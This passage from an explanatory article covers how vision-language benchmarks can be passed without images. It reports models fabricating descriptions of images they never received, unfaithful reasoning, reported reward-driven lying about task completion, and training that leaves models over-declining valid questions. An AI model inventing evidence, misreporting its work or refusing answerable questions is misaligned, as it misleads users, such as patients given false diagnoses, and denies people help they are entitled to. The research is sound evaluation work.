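The training helped a lot on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose questions are generated automatically from templates. On MMMU, it didn't raise the average probability that the model assigned to the right option, although accuracy rose by 5.4 points. Still, GPT-4o's success on MMMU without images seems to come mostly from prior knowledge, whereas VSI-Bench has patterns that a model must first learn.

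An ordinary no-image test can miss those patterns. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored close to the 25% chance level on both the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench and MMStar, a benchmark whose designers selected questions that need their images. Training raised its score by 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar.

Even developers who don't train a model on the test itself can accidentally teach it the same patterns. Brown and colleagues used the VSI-Bench templates to write 10,000 new questions about other rooms, and trained a vision-language model on them. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. Someone who saw only the first figure would probably conclude the model had become much better at judging space.

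Models can also benefit when some correct answers are more common than others, without learning anything about the test. In the study with the cubes, three models had to say, without seeing any images, how many floors of an object were visible. They answered "3" every time and were right in 43% of cases. On a question about connected colours, they always answered "0" and were right in 51% of cases.

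### The super-guesser

Asadi and colleagues built a model they call a "super-guesser" by training Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with about 3 billion parameters, to answer questions about chest X-rays without the images. They trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions. Then they tested it on other questions from the same collection, including a set that isn't public.

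The super-guesser never received an X-ray, but it beat every leading vision-language model in the comparison, all of which had the images. It also beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of the explanations it wrote for its answers were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

The model is unlikely to have memorised the test, because it came out about nine months before ReXVQA and should not have had access to the private questions. But keeping questions private only prevents a model from memorising them. If the private questions come from the same hospitals and writing process as the public ones, a model can learn patterns from the public questions and use them on the private ones.

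The result is strong evidence that the wording of ReXVQA's questions and options contains enough information to choose the right answer more often than radiologists do. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore not enough to show that a model can read a chest X-ray. Some of the information may come from habits of the question writers, such as a typical way of phrasing the right option, and some may be medical knowledge, such as which findings are common or tend to occur together. A model would learn both from 100,000 questions about chest X-rays.

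The super-guesser's score is much weaker evidence about the leading models. The super-guesser was trained on 100,000 questions with their answers, and there is no sign that the other models had similar training. They also scored lower, so they can't have used the same patterns as fully. They may have used some of them, but finding out would require testing them on ReXVQA without the images. Asadi and colleagues write that the super-guesser's explanations call into question the visual reasoning of current models "in broad terms", but later in the paper they say that they don't claim models never use images.

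The result also doesn't show that the super-guesser is better than a radiologist at anything except this test. It had studied 100,000 of the test's questions, which the radiologists had not. If a doctor gave it a new patient's X-ray and asked what was wrong, it couldn't process the image and would have no answer options to choose from.

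## Tests that separate reasoning from guessing

A model's score without images includes lucky guesses as well as answers it worked out from the text. Arithmetic can correct for most of the lucky guesses, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the model relies on the text when it also has the picture.

### The correction for guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If the chance level is c, its accuracy will be k + (1 − k) × c. Solving for k gives the usual correction:

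- k = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

A model at chance level gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1.

GPT-5.1's results on MicroVQA, the test with microscope images, show how much difference this makes. Asadi and colleagues report 43.8% without the images and 61.5% with them, so the model seems to have kept 71% of its accuracy. There are five options, so chance is 20%:

- without images: (0.438 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 0.298
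- with images: (0.615 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 0.519

After the correction, it kept only about 57% (0.298 ÷ 0.519). *MicroVQA* (2025), which introduced the test, puts random guessing at 22.0%, presumably because some questions have fewer than five options. Using that figure lowers the ratio to about 55%. The correction matters even more for Gemini 3 Pro, which was closer to chance without the images. It scored 32.1% without them and 68.8% with them, which gives a raw ratio of 47% and a corrected ratio of about 25% if chance is 20%.

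The formula is right only if the model guesses evenly among all the options whenever it can't work out the answer. If a model rules out two of five options as absurd and guesses among the other three, it will score 33%, and the formula will give k = 0.17 even though the model worked out none of the answers.

Refusals cause the opposite error. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, gave several models 175 medical questions with the images removed. GPT-4o got only 3.4% right, because it often declined to answer. With five options, that makes k about −0.21, below the 0 expected from random guessing. A corrected no-image score therefore measures how far the model beat random choice, by whatever means, and isn't really a measure of knowledge.

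### Changing the answer options

The 175 questions came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and clinicians had agreed that each one required its picture. Some ask only "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 still got 37.7% right without the pictures. Gu and colleagues changed the answer options to find out how.

The researchers first shuffled the answer options. Without images, GPT-5's score fell to 32.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 37.1% to 33.1%, and o3's fell from 37.7% to 31.4%, while o4-mini's stayed at 33.7%. The researchers take these drops as a sign that models rely on the position of the answer. But when GPT-5 had the images, shuffling raised its score by eight questions, which the researchers say was probably due to chance or to less distracting options. If chance can explain that rise, it could also explain GPT-5's drop without images, which was ten questions.

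Shuffling the answer options rules out a fixed position as the explanation for any remaining accuracy. It would have exposed the flaw in the cube-counting test, where the right answer was always third. But it doesn't remove any cues in the wording, such as one option that differs from the others.

Gu and colleagues replaced wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. With all four replaced, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20.0%, exactly chance. With images, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, probably because irrelevant options are easy to rule out when the model has the image, such as a broken bone when the image shows a rash. The fall to chance suggests that the model had identified the right options either by comparing them with the original wrong ones or by remembering the whole set, since the right options alone were not enough.

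Replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" raised GPT-5's no-image score by about five points. Gu and colleagues see this as evidence that models answer by elimination, but a random guesser who never picks "Unknown" would also gain five points by choosing among four options instead of five. The result shows more clearly that GPT-5 rarely chose "Unknown".

Adding options makes lucky guesses rarer but doesn't remove cues. GLM-5.3 still scored 41.9% without images on the version of MMMU-Pro with more options. *DARE* (Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić, 2025) lowers the chance level without adding options by letting any number of the four be correct, including none. That allows 16 possible answers, so chance falls from 25% to 6.25%. Gemini Flash averaged 55.5% on counting questions when it was told that exactly one option was right. It averaged 48.5% on questions that also had one right option when it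 wasn't told this.

A more drastic change is to remove the options and have the model write its own answer. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of LLMs in Multimodal Evaluation Benchmarks*, did this with 648 MMMU questions and eight open models. Their "gap rate" is the same as visual dependence. These are averages over the eight models, calculated from their results:

| Format | Accuracy with the image | Visual dependence |
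|---|---|---|
| Original options | 62.7% | 0.15 |
| Shuffled options | 57.2% | 0.13 |
| No options | 10.1% | 0.35 |

Shuffling the options barely changed visual dependence, while removing them more than doubled it. This is consistent with the models having relied heavily on the options. But accuracy also collapsed without them, which made visual dependence a ratio of two small numbers, and such ratios can mislead. Qwen2-VL-7B had the highest visual dependence without options, at 0.60, yet its image gain fell from about 14 percentage points to 7.

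The scoring may also explain some of the collapse. A program looked for the reference answer in the model's reply, so a correct answer in different words could count as wrong. Questions that begin "Which of the following" also make little sense without the options.

Open-ended questions remove any cues from answer options, but a model can still get the answer from the question, general knowledge or its training data.

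### Repeating the question

To reduce the effect of lucky guesses, Sterz and colleagues asked each question with three different sets of four options and counted it as correct only if the model was right all three times. A random guesser would get all three right on about one question in 64. On counting questions, Gemini Flash scored 57.2% with one set of options and 36.4% when it had to be right on all three.

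Under the guessing correction, a score of 57.2% with four options corresponds to k = 0.43. If Gemini Flash had always answered 43% of the questions correctly and guessed at random on the rest, it would have been right all three times on about 44% of the questions. It did worse than that, so dividing the questions into those it reliably answers and those it guesses is too simple. On some questions, the model probably leaned towards the right number but changed its answer when the options changed.

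Another method is to rotate the options (ABCD, BCDA and so on) and require the right answer in every rotation. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) scored multiple-choice questions this way in PoVisLE, a test of Polish culture and language with 2,366 questions about 1,117 images. Random guessing would score 0.38%, but GPT-5.4 scored 24.0% without the images.

GPT-5.4's score may not be evidence of a serious leak. Suppose a model without the picture always prefers the same one of four city names, for no good reason. It will choose that name in every rotation and be right on about a quarter of such questions. PoVisLE has 4.29 options per question on average, so consistent but uninformed choices would produce a score close to GPT-5.4's. Repeating each question with the options rotated rules out random guessing and a preference for a position, but not a stable preference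 for certain words. The official chance level doesn't account for that preference.

### Asking about the steps

*MMEVALPRO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checks for guessing by testing models on the steps needed to reach an answer. The researchers took questions from MMMU and two other illustrated benchmarks and added two new questions to each, one about what the picture shows and one about the knowledge required. A model gets credit only if it answers all three correctly, a measure called "genuine accuracy".

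| | Original question right | All three right |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 31.3% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o without images | 53.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o with images | 64.7% | 30.1% |
| Graduate students | 72.7% | 62.9% |

GPT-4o kept 82% of its score on the original questions without the images, but only 27% on the sets of three questions. The extra questions make it harder to succeed without the images.

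These tests are less good at showing how the model reached its original answer. Much of the drop in score occurs because three right answers are harder to get than one. If GPT-4o's answers to the three questions had been unrelated, its separate scores with images would have given it about 28% on the sets of three, close to the 30.1% it got. The same calculation gives about 55% for the graduate students, who got 62.9%. The students' answers to the three questions seem more closely related than GPT-4o's.

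GPT-4o answered one item from the benchmark correctly but got two related questions wrong. In the item, the lines that halve angles B and C of triangle ABC meet at O, angle A is 110 degrees, and the solver has to find angle BOC. GPT-4o used the right formula, 90 + 110/2, and answered 145 degrees. But when asked how many triangles the figure contains, it said five instead of two, and when asked for the general relation between angles A and BOC, it picked the wrong formula.

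The second mistake is a real inconsistency, because GPT-4o had just used the right formula. The first is little evidence about the original answer, because the text contains everything needed to find the angle without counting triangles. Failing an extra question is evidence of guessing only if the original solution depends on what that question tests. Passing both questions is also inconclusive, since a model can read a picture correctly and still take its answer from the wording.

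### The picture without the question

Kołos and colleagues also removed the question and left the picture and the options. If a photograph shows a castle and the options are four castles, nobody needs to be told what the question is. These are the results on PoVisLE's multiple-choice questions:

| Model | Everything | No question | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B (thinking) | 65.9% | 56.0% | 29.1% |
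| Gemma 4 31B (thinking) | 64.1% | 51.8% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 47.7% | 24.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3% | 53.0% | 4.4% |

(Claude Sonnet 5's very low score without images may mean that it declined to answer or kept changing its choice.)

The six model versions tested without the question scored between 39.5% and 56.0%, even though the researchers had already revised questions that models could often answer from the picture and options alone. All six scored 0% on open questions, which had no options from which the models could infer what was being asked.

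These models probably used the pictures, since they did far worse with only the question and options. PoVisLE's questions are supposed to require several steps of reasoning about language and culture. A high score without the question suggests that matching the picture to an option may be enough, in which case the item mostly tests recognition. Removing the question can't show whether its wording gives away the answer.

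### Available cues and used cues

Success without the image shows that a cue is available, but none of the tests so far can show whether the model relies on that cue when it has the image.

Two hypothetical models each score 75% with images and 45% without them. Model A answers from the text whenever it can and uses the picture only for the other 30% of questions that it gets right. Model B answers from the picture whenever there is one and uses the text only when there isn't. Both have the same image gain and visual dependence. Shuffling the options or correcting for guesses might not distinguish them either.

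The same problem arises with ordinary text questions, which models can often answer from the options alone. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether this ability explains why some models rank above others. They used pairs of questions with the same options but different answers. In one pair, the options are "the sun" and "the rain", and the answer is "the sun" for the first question and "the rain" for the second. A model that relies on the options alone can get both right only by luck.

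Writing such questions by hand is slow, so Balepur and Rudinger searched for them in a collection of 7,611 commonsense questions. They linked two questions if the right answer to each was nearly the same as a wrong option for the other. They then picked as many linked pairs as possible without using any question twice, and gave both questions in each pair the same two options, which were their right answers. This produced 820 questions.

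Twelve models took both the original test and the new one, with the questions included. A model that owed its rank to cues in the options should have dropped in the new ranking, but none dropped markedly. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between the two rankings, was 0.88 when the models first saw five solved examples and 0.91 when they saw ten. Tau is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so 0.88 means that about 62 kept their order and four switched. The same models often beat random guessing on the original test when they saw only the options, so the cues were available, but they don't explain the ranking.

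This doesn't prove that the models ignored the cues. If all twelve relied on them about equally, every score could be too high and the ranking would still hold. Balepur and Rudinger's evidence is good for judging whether one model relies on the cues more than another, but weaker for judging how much they all do.

### Swapping the picture

The equivalent test for picture puzzles keeps the question and options but changes the picture so that a different answer becomes correct, much as Goyal and colleagues did with paired photographs. If the model switches to the new correct answer, the picture must have caused the switch, because the text is the same. In the imaginary example, model A would keep its old answer wherever it had relied on the text, so it would score 30% on the new pictures. Model B would still score 75%, as long as the new pictures were equally easy to read.

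Swapping in a different picture also leaves the model with an ordinary question about an image, whereas removing the picture can make the model refuse or try something it wouldn't otherwise do.

Gu and colleagues tried this on 40 medical questions, replacing each picture with one that fitted a wrong option:

| Model | Original picture | Swapped picture | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% | 135.0% |
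| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% | 128.3% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% | 129.2% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% | 109.2% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% | 78.4% |

The researchers emphasise the falls in score and conclude that the models failed to revise their answers. The sums of the two scores support a more favourable view of GPT-5. If a model ignores the picture, its two scores can't add up to more than 100% except by luck. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it must have been right on both versions of at least 35% of the questions, and on those its answer followed the picture. GPT-4o's sum is too low to show whether it used the picture.

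GPT-5 had scored well above chance without images on other questions from the same journal, but it can also use the pictures when it has them. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder to interpret, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5's 32-point fall came from sticking to old answers.

Recording which wrong answer a model gives helps separate reasoning from guessing. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 197 pairs of pictures in which an edit changed a familiar number, such as how many legs an animal has. A small model, Qwen-3B, answered 138 of the normal pictures correctly but only six of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same answer after the edit. This is strong evidence that the model wasn't counting, but it still used the picture. For example, it had to see what kind of animal was shown before it could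 answer "How many legs does this animal have?" with the usual number.

Larger models make the same mistake less often. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) edited pictures of birds, logos, household objects and other things to contradict what is normally true. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the original pictures and 46.7% on the edited ones. It gave the normally true answer on 51.3% of the edited pictures, and the remaining 2.0% of its answers were wrong or unclear in some other way.

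These figures probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the prompts stated the normal fact before asking the question. Some of the errors also occurred because the models couldn't see the relevant detail clearly. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points when it received an enlarged view of the relevant part of the image. Enlarging didn't help most of the open models, so they either still couldn't make out the detail or didn't rely on it.

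*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that image generators often failed to produce unambiguous edited pictures, partly, it seems, because they also tend to produce familiar shapes and colours. If a five-legged dog's fifth leg looks like a smudge, "four" is a reasonable answer. Editing can also leave traces that affect the model being tested in other ways. The paper addresses this by having the image generator redraw the normal pictures too, so that both versions come from the same source.

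A swap also needs a control, which is a change to the picture that should leave the answer alone. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) has one in a test where the model counts objects in one quarter of a picture. Some swaps recolour objects in that quarter, so that the right count changes. The control recolours an object in another quarter. A model that changes its count after the control is reacting to the edit and not to the thing it was supposed to count. (The researchers make these swaps while the model is already writing its answer, by replacing the numbers that it computed from the image and keeping the words it has written so far.)

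### Why a convincing explanation isn't enough

Reading a model's reasoning is much easier than running these tests, but it doesn't reliably show whether the model used the picture. A model can write a sensible account of a picture without using it, as the super-guesser did with chest X-rays. Gu and colleagues also found correct answers whose reasoning cited features the pictures didn't contain.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) measured how well models' explanations reflect what affects their answers. The researchers removed one object, such as a backpack, from each photograph and recorded how much the model's probabilities for the possible answers changed. They then checked whether the model's reasoning had mentioned the object. If the reasoning were a reliable guide to what affects the answer, it would mention the objects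 whose removal substantially changed the probabilities and mostly leave out the rest.

For reasoning that the models wrote before answering, the correlation between mention and effect averaged 0.200 on one set of questions and 0.129 on the other across eight open models. Squaring these figures shows that mentions account for about 4% and 2% of the variation. Explanations written after the answer had somewhat higher correlations, 0.303 and 0.264.

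The true link may be stronger, because the measurements contain errors. In a check of 141 examples, about 12% had a faulty edit or a wrong description of it. But editing alone doesn't explain the shifts in the answers. For one model, removing an object moved the probabilities nearly twice as far as just passing the photograph through the editing program.

Reasoning can still be useful evidence when it contains details that the model couldn't have guessed. If a model correctly lists the number of dots in each part of a drawing, it almost certainly got those numbers from the drawing. A statement such as "The scan shows a clear abnormality in the left lung" is much weaker evidence, because a model could write that about many scans without seeing any of them. Even a correct list doesn't prove that the model used it to reach the final answer. Changing the dots and asking again would test that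 directly.

### Testing one puzzle

In a puzzle invented as an example, a drawing shows four clocks. The first three read 1:00, 2:30 and 4:00, and the fourth has no hands. The question is "What time should the last clock show?" and the options are 4:30, 5:00, 5:30 and 6:00. Each clock is an hour and a half ahead of the one before it, so the answer is 5:30.

1. **Remove the drawing.** Ask the question 20 times with the options in random order. Guessing would give about five right answers, and ten or more would happen by luck only about 1.4% of the time. If the model gets ten or more, it has found a cue or just likes 5:30.
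2. **Remove the options as well.** Nothing in the question points to a particular time. If the model still keeps writing 5:30, it may remember the puzzle.
3. **Put the drawing back and ask for a written answer.** If the answer is wrong, ask what the first three clocks show. If the model misreads them, it has a problem with seeing. If it reads them correctly, the problem is more likely to be in the reasoning.
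4. **If the answer is right, swap the drawing.** Make the first two clocks read 2:00 and 3:00, and leave the third at 4:00. The right answer is now 5:00. Don't change a word of the text.
5. **Make a change that shouldn't matter.** Go back to the original drawing and colour the clocks blue. The answer should still be 5:30.

A model that answers 5:30, then 5:00, then 5:30 is using the times on the clocks, even if it also did well without the drawing. If it still answers 5:30 after the swap, researchers can ask it to read the new clocks. If it reads them correctly and still answers 5:30, it probably didn't get its first answer from the clocks. To judge a whole benchmark, researchers would have to swap the pictures in a good sample of its questions, because a model may use the picture for one puzzle and the wording for another.

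## When models describe an image they were never given

Suppose someone types out the puzzle with the four clocks but forgets to attach the drawing. A model might reply, "The clocks show 2:30, 3:30 and 4:30, so the last one should show 5:30." The answer is right, but the clocks in the drawing read 1:00, 2:30 and 4:00. Asadi and colleagues call such a reply a mirage. It describes an image nobody supplied and doesn't say that the image is missing.

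### Mirages, misreadings and open guesses

If the model had received the drawing and read 2:30 as 2:15, that would be an ordinary error about a real picture. Researchers usually call this kind of invented detail a hallucination. Asadi and colleagues distinguish hallucinations, where a model adds false details to a situation it has otherwise understood, from mirages, where it is wrong about the situation itself because there is no picture. Better image recognition would help a model read the clock, but it would not help when the drawing is missing.

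A model that replies "I can't see a drawing, but my best guess is 5:30" is making an open guess. The user gets the same answer as from the mirage, but also learns how unreliable it is.

An answer of just "5:30" is harder to classify because it contains neither a description of an image nor an admission that the image is missing. Many benchmark prompts ask for only a letter or a number, so accuracy without images doesn't measure how often mirages occur. Some correct answers include no description, and many mirages come with wrong answers.

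### Two hundred questions about nothing

To count mirages, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories from medicine, science, technical subjects and everyday scenes. Each question asks about an image that was not provided. A typical example is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers sent each question exactly as written, with no other instructions. GPT-5 then judged the replies, counting a reply as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor showed any uncertainty.

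The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each produced mirages more than 60% of the time, averaged over the categories. Some newer versions did so more often than the versions they replaced. The invented details could be as specific as a car's licence plate number or an expiry date.

The judge's question doesn't quite match the definition of a mirage. A reply of just "5:30" would count as a mirage without describing anything, while "The clocks seem to show 2:30 and 3:30" might not count, because "seem" expresses doubt. The 60% is therefore the share of replies that neither admitted the problem nor hedged, though most replies probably did describe something, since the questions are open-ended.

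When the researchers added instructions like those commonly used in benchmark tests, most models produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time. The wording of their own benchmark prompts may explain why. For VQA-RAD, the set of yes/no questions about scans, they told the model falsely that it had been given a radiology image and limited its answer to three words, which left it almost no room to correct them.

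In another test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching any. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases were more common overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt stated "number of image attachments: 1", which made the test harder than simply leaving the image out. This resembles an upload that fails after the software has counted the file. The stated count gives a model some reason to assume that there is an image, but doesn't justify describing it.

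### Asking the model to guess

To measure how many questions a model can answer without their images, a researcher can remove the images silently or tell the model that they are gone. The model has the same information about the answer in both cases, so one might expect the same score.

Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 twice on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. They first removed the images without telling the model. In the second run, they added a note that the image had been removed and told the model to give its best guess and its reason. Accuracy was lower with the note on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of the 30 subjects, higher in five and the same in two. If the note made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in a thousand tries, so the drop is probably real.

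The researchers think the model answers in two ways. When it recognizes that the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from the text of the question. When it doesn't, it makes up a plausible image and behaves as though it had been given one, drawing on associations it wouldn't otherwise use, including hidden patterns in the benchmark.

But the note could also have lowered the score in more ordinary ways. A model told to guess may think less carefully, decline more questions, or spread its answers over options it would normally have rejected. Refusals alone can lower a score sharply, as they did when GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the medical journal questions. The note also changed three things at once by revealing that the image was gone, asking for a guess, and asking for a written reason. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is an inference.

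A few further runs would help to decide between these explanations:

- **Split the note up.** Researchers could tell the model that the image is missing but ask it to work as carefully as it can, and compare the length of its reasoning with that in the silent run. If the score recovers, reduced effort was the cause.
- **Set refusals aside.** If the two runs score the same on the questions that the model answered both times, there is no need for a second way of answering.
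- **Ask for an imagined image.** The model could be told that the image is missing and asked to picture a likely one before it answers. If making up an image is what helps, this should restore the score even though the model knows the truth.
- **Use freshly written questions.** A new set without the old benchmark's patterns should remove the advantage of silent removal if those patterns produced it. If the cause is caution, the gap should remain.

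Whatever the cause, the result matters to people who build benchmarks, because some of them look for flawed questions by asking a model to guess without the image. With GPT-5.1, this check would have missed some questions that the model could answer without the image when the prompt did not mention one.

### Why ordinary training permits it

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* traces mirages to how developers train these models. In ordinary training, a model receives an image and a question and assigns a probability to each possible answer. Its penalty, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. The penalty is zero when that probability is 100% and grows as the probability falls.

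Now compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores every image. The difference between their average penalties is:

- cost of ignoring the image = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here A is the answer, Q the question and V the image. H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer given the question, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty given both the question and the image. The amount of information lost by ignoring the image is therefore the amount that the image adds to the question.

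Suppose a training set has many photographs with the question "What colour is the banana?" and 99 bananas in 100 are yellow. A model that reads the photographs perfectly has no penalty. One that ignores them and always gives "yellow" a probability of 99% has a tiny penalty on each yellow banana and a large one on the occasional green one, for an average of about 0.08 bits per question. In the arrow puzzle, where the four directions are equally likely, the average penalty for ignoring the picture is 2 bits, about 25 times as much. So if most training questions resemble the banana question, training barely favours a model that uses the image.

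The number of questions that resemble it depends on the subject. Across the paper's ten collections of questions, adding the images raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points.

Ignoring the image adds a little error, so the best possible model would still use the picture of the bananas. The paper offers a hypothesis, which doesn't follow from the formula, for why real training might not produce that model. The language model has been trained on a lot of text about bananas before it receives any pictures, so it already gives good answers from the text, and this leaves little error for the image side to learn from.

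Ignoring a picture is also different from describing one that isn't there. A model that reads every picture perfectly could still produce mirages, because every question in ordinary training data comes with the image it is about. Training therefore neither rewards nor penalizes what the model does when the image is missing. The paper's hypothesis is that the model then acts as if it had the sort of image that usually comes with such a question.

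If that is right, it would explain the alarming diagnoses. People tend to photograph and publish moles that turned out to be interesting, so the usual image for a question about a mole may well show a melanoma. Nobody has shown that models do this averaging, but the guess fits what Gemini 3 Pro did.

Rewards later in training can make this problem worse. In its announcement of GPT-5, OpenAI says that reasoning models may learn to lie about completing a task, or to be overconfident, because doing so earns them a reward. A model that gets a point for each right answer and nothing for "I can't see the image" can raise its score by guessing.

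### Training a model to decline

If the problem is that training never covers missing images, the obvious fix is to include them. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* does this with a two-stage method called TIDE. The first stage trains the projector, which turns the encoder's output into image tokens, to match each question with its own image rather than four others. In the second, the model sees each question four times: with the right image, with a black image, with a wrong image from the same field (such as another radiology scan), and with a wrong image from a different field. It learns to answer in the first case and to say what is wrong in the other three.

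The paper counts a reply as a mirage if the image is black or wrong but the model answers as though it supported the question. This definition is broader than Asadi and colleagues' because it includes cases where the model is given the wrong image. Ten open models had mirage rates of 45.0 to 88.2% before training and 2.9 to 18.1% afterwards. Some of the models were trained more than once, from different random starting points.

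A separate experiment shows which training examples mattered. The researchers retrained one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using only the second stage and leaving out some of the examples. The table gives the share of mirages for each kind of bad image, and the share of questions that the model failed to answer when it had the right image:

| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Right image, no answer |
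|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Right and black images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Further training on right images alone made the model answer nearly everything, as one would expect if nothing in that data calls for declining. The model may also have learned to give short answers, which leave no room for a caveat. Adding black images to the training stopped mirages for black images but did almost nothing for wrong ones. Teaching the model to decline unanswerable questions about a right image hardly carried over either. The model learned to recognise particular kinds of bad input rather than to check in general what it has been given, so training only on blank images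 is unlikely to protect against a mixed-up scan.

The first stage, meant to make the model use the image, did little to help on its own. With only that stage, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate rose from 45.0% to 72.6%. The mathematical proof covers a different version of the first stage, which left the mirage rate close to its original level when the researchers tried it. The results therefore support the claim about missing examples much better than the claim that ignoring images carries little penalty.

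TIDE also makes models decline when they shouldn't. Across four full training runs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B left between 3.5 and 25.0% of questions with the right image unanswered, compared with 2.6% before training. The lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, came from a run of InternVL3-8B that left 44.3% of valid questions unanswered. Its accuracy on valid questions fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. A model that declined every question would have a mirage rate of zero. Simply instructing Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain when the image didn't support the question cut its mirage rate to 7.0%, but it then left 38.0% of valid questions unanswered.

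The training carried over to new material. When the researchers left one of the ten fields out of the training, the mirage rate in that field averaged 9.0%, compared with 8.5% when all ten were included. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy with the right images barely changed.

The figures for wrong images from the same field are the least certain. Two people who checked a sample of replies disagreed on 46 of 140 of these cases, compared with 13 of 140 for black images. The automatic judge also labeled more replies as mirages than people did, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training.

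### Looking for mirages inside the model

All of these tests catch a model when its image is missing or wrong. More worryingly, a model may sometimes ignore a correct image and write the description it would have written without it, and the reply would look normal. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

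To get examples, they first had each model answer the same question with and without its image. They labelled the reply given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. They left out the cases in between. They also had GPT-4o mini reword each question four times, because a small change of wording sometimes changed the label. This gave them pairs of replies about the same image and nearly the same question, one with each label.

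They then trained probes, small programs that try to predict the label from the activations. On the paired examples, the simplest probes were right 57 to 75% of the time for two open models, where guessing would give 50%. A program given only the words of the replies was right 45 to 67% of the time. The probes did better in every comparison, by 1 to 13 percentage points, so the activations seem to contain information that the words don't. The signal is modest, though, and it looks slightly stronger than it is because the researchers report the best of several ways of averaging the activations.

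Another kind of probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, was right 71 to 97% of the time. Some of that accuracy could come from traces of the model's reply rather than from detecting a mirage. The label depends on what the model wrote without the image, and a reply such as "I can't see an image" leaves its own traces in the activations.

The labels are also only an indirect measure of whether a model used the image. Suppose a model is asked which organ a scan shows and answers "the lungs" both with and without the scan. It may have used the scan the first time and guessed the second, but the label would still be "mirage-like".

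Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages come in two forms. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores images. In the other, it builds something like a false image internally and answers from that. Their evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where 98% of the mirage-like replies were to questions that seem impossible to answer without the scan, compared with about 50–60% on the other two benchmarks. One of the models also got less help from the wording on VQA-RAD than on the others. They reason that if the text can't supply the answer, a false image must have. But when they trained separate probes on questions that seemed to need the image and questions that didn't, neither kind worked better, though we would expect a difference if there were two distinct forms.

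The researchers present the two forms as a hypothesis. To test it, they would have to change the activations, because a probe that only predicts labels can't show whether the supposed false image affects the model's response. If weakening that image made the model ask for the missing scan or change its answer, that would be good evidence that the false image caused the original response.

### What developers have found

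For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. Its o3 model gave deceptive replies 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with important parts removed, including questions about missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. This is the same basic fix as in TIDE, applied to a much larger model. o3 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways, but it is hard to attribute such a large drop in the behavior OpenAI targeted to anything but this training.

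The improvement didn't last. In December, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported on two later models and separated questions with strict rules about the form of the answer, such as "Only output an integer", from those with looser ones:

| Model | August 2025 | December 2025, strict format | December 2025, looser format |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | – | – |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 9% | – | – |
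| GPT-5.1 Thinking | – | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | – | 88.8% | 54% |

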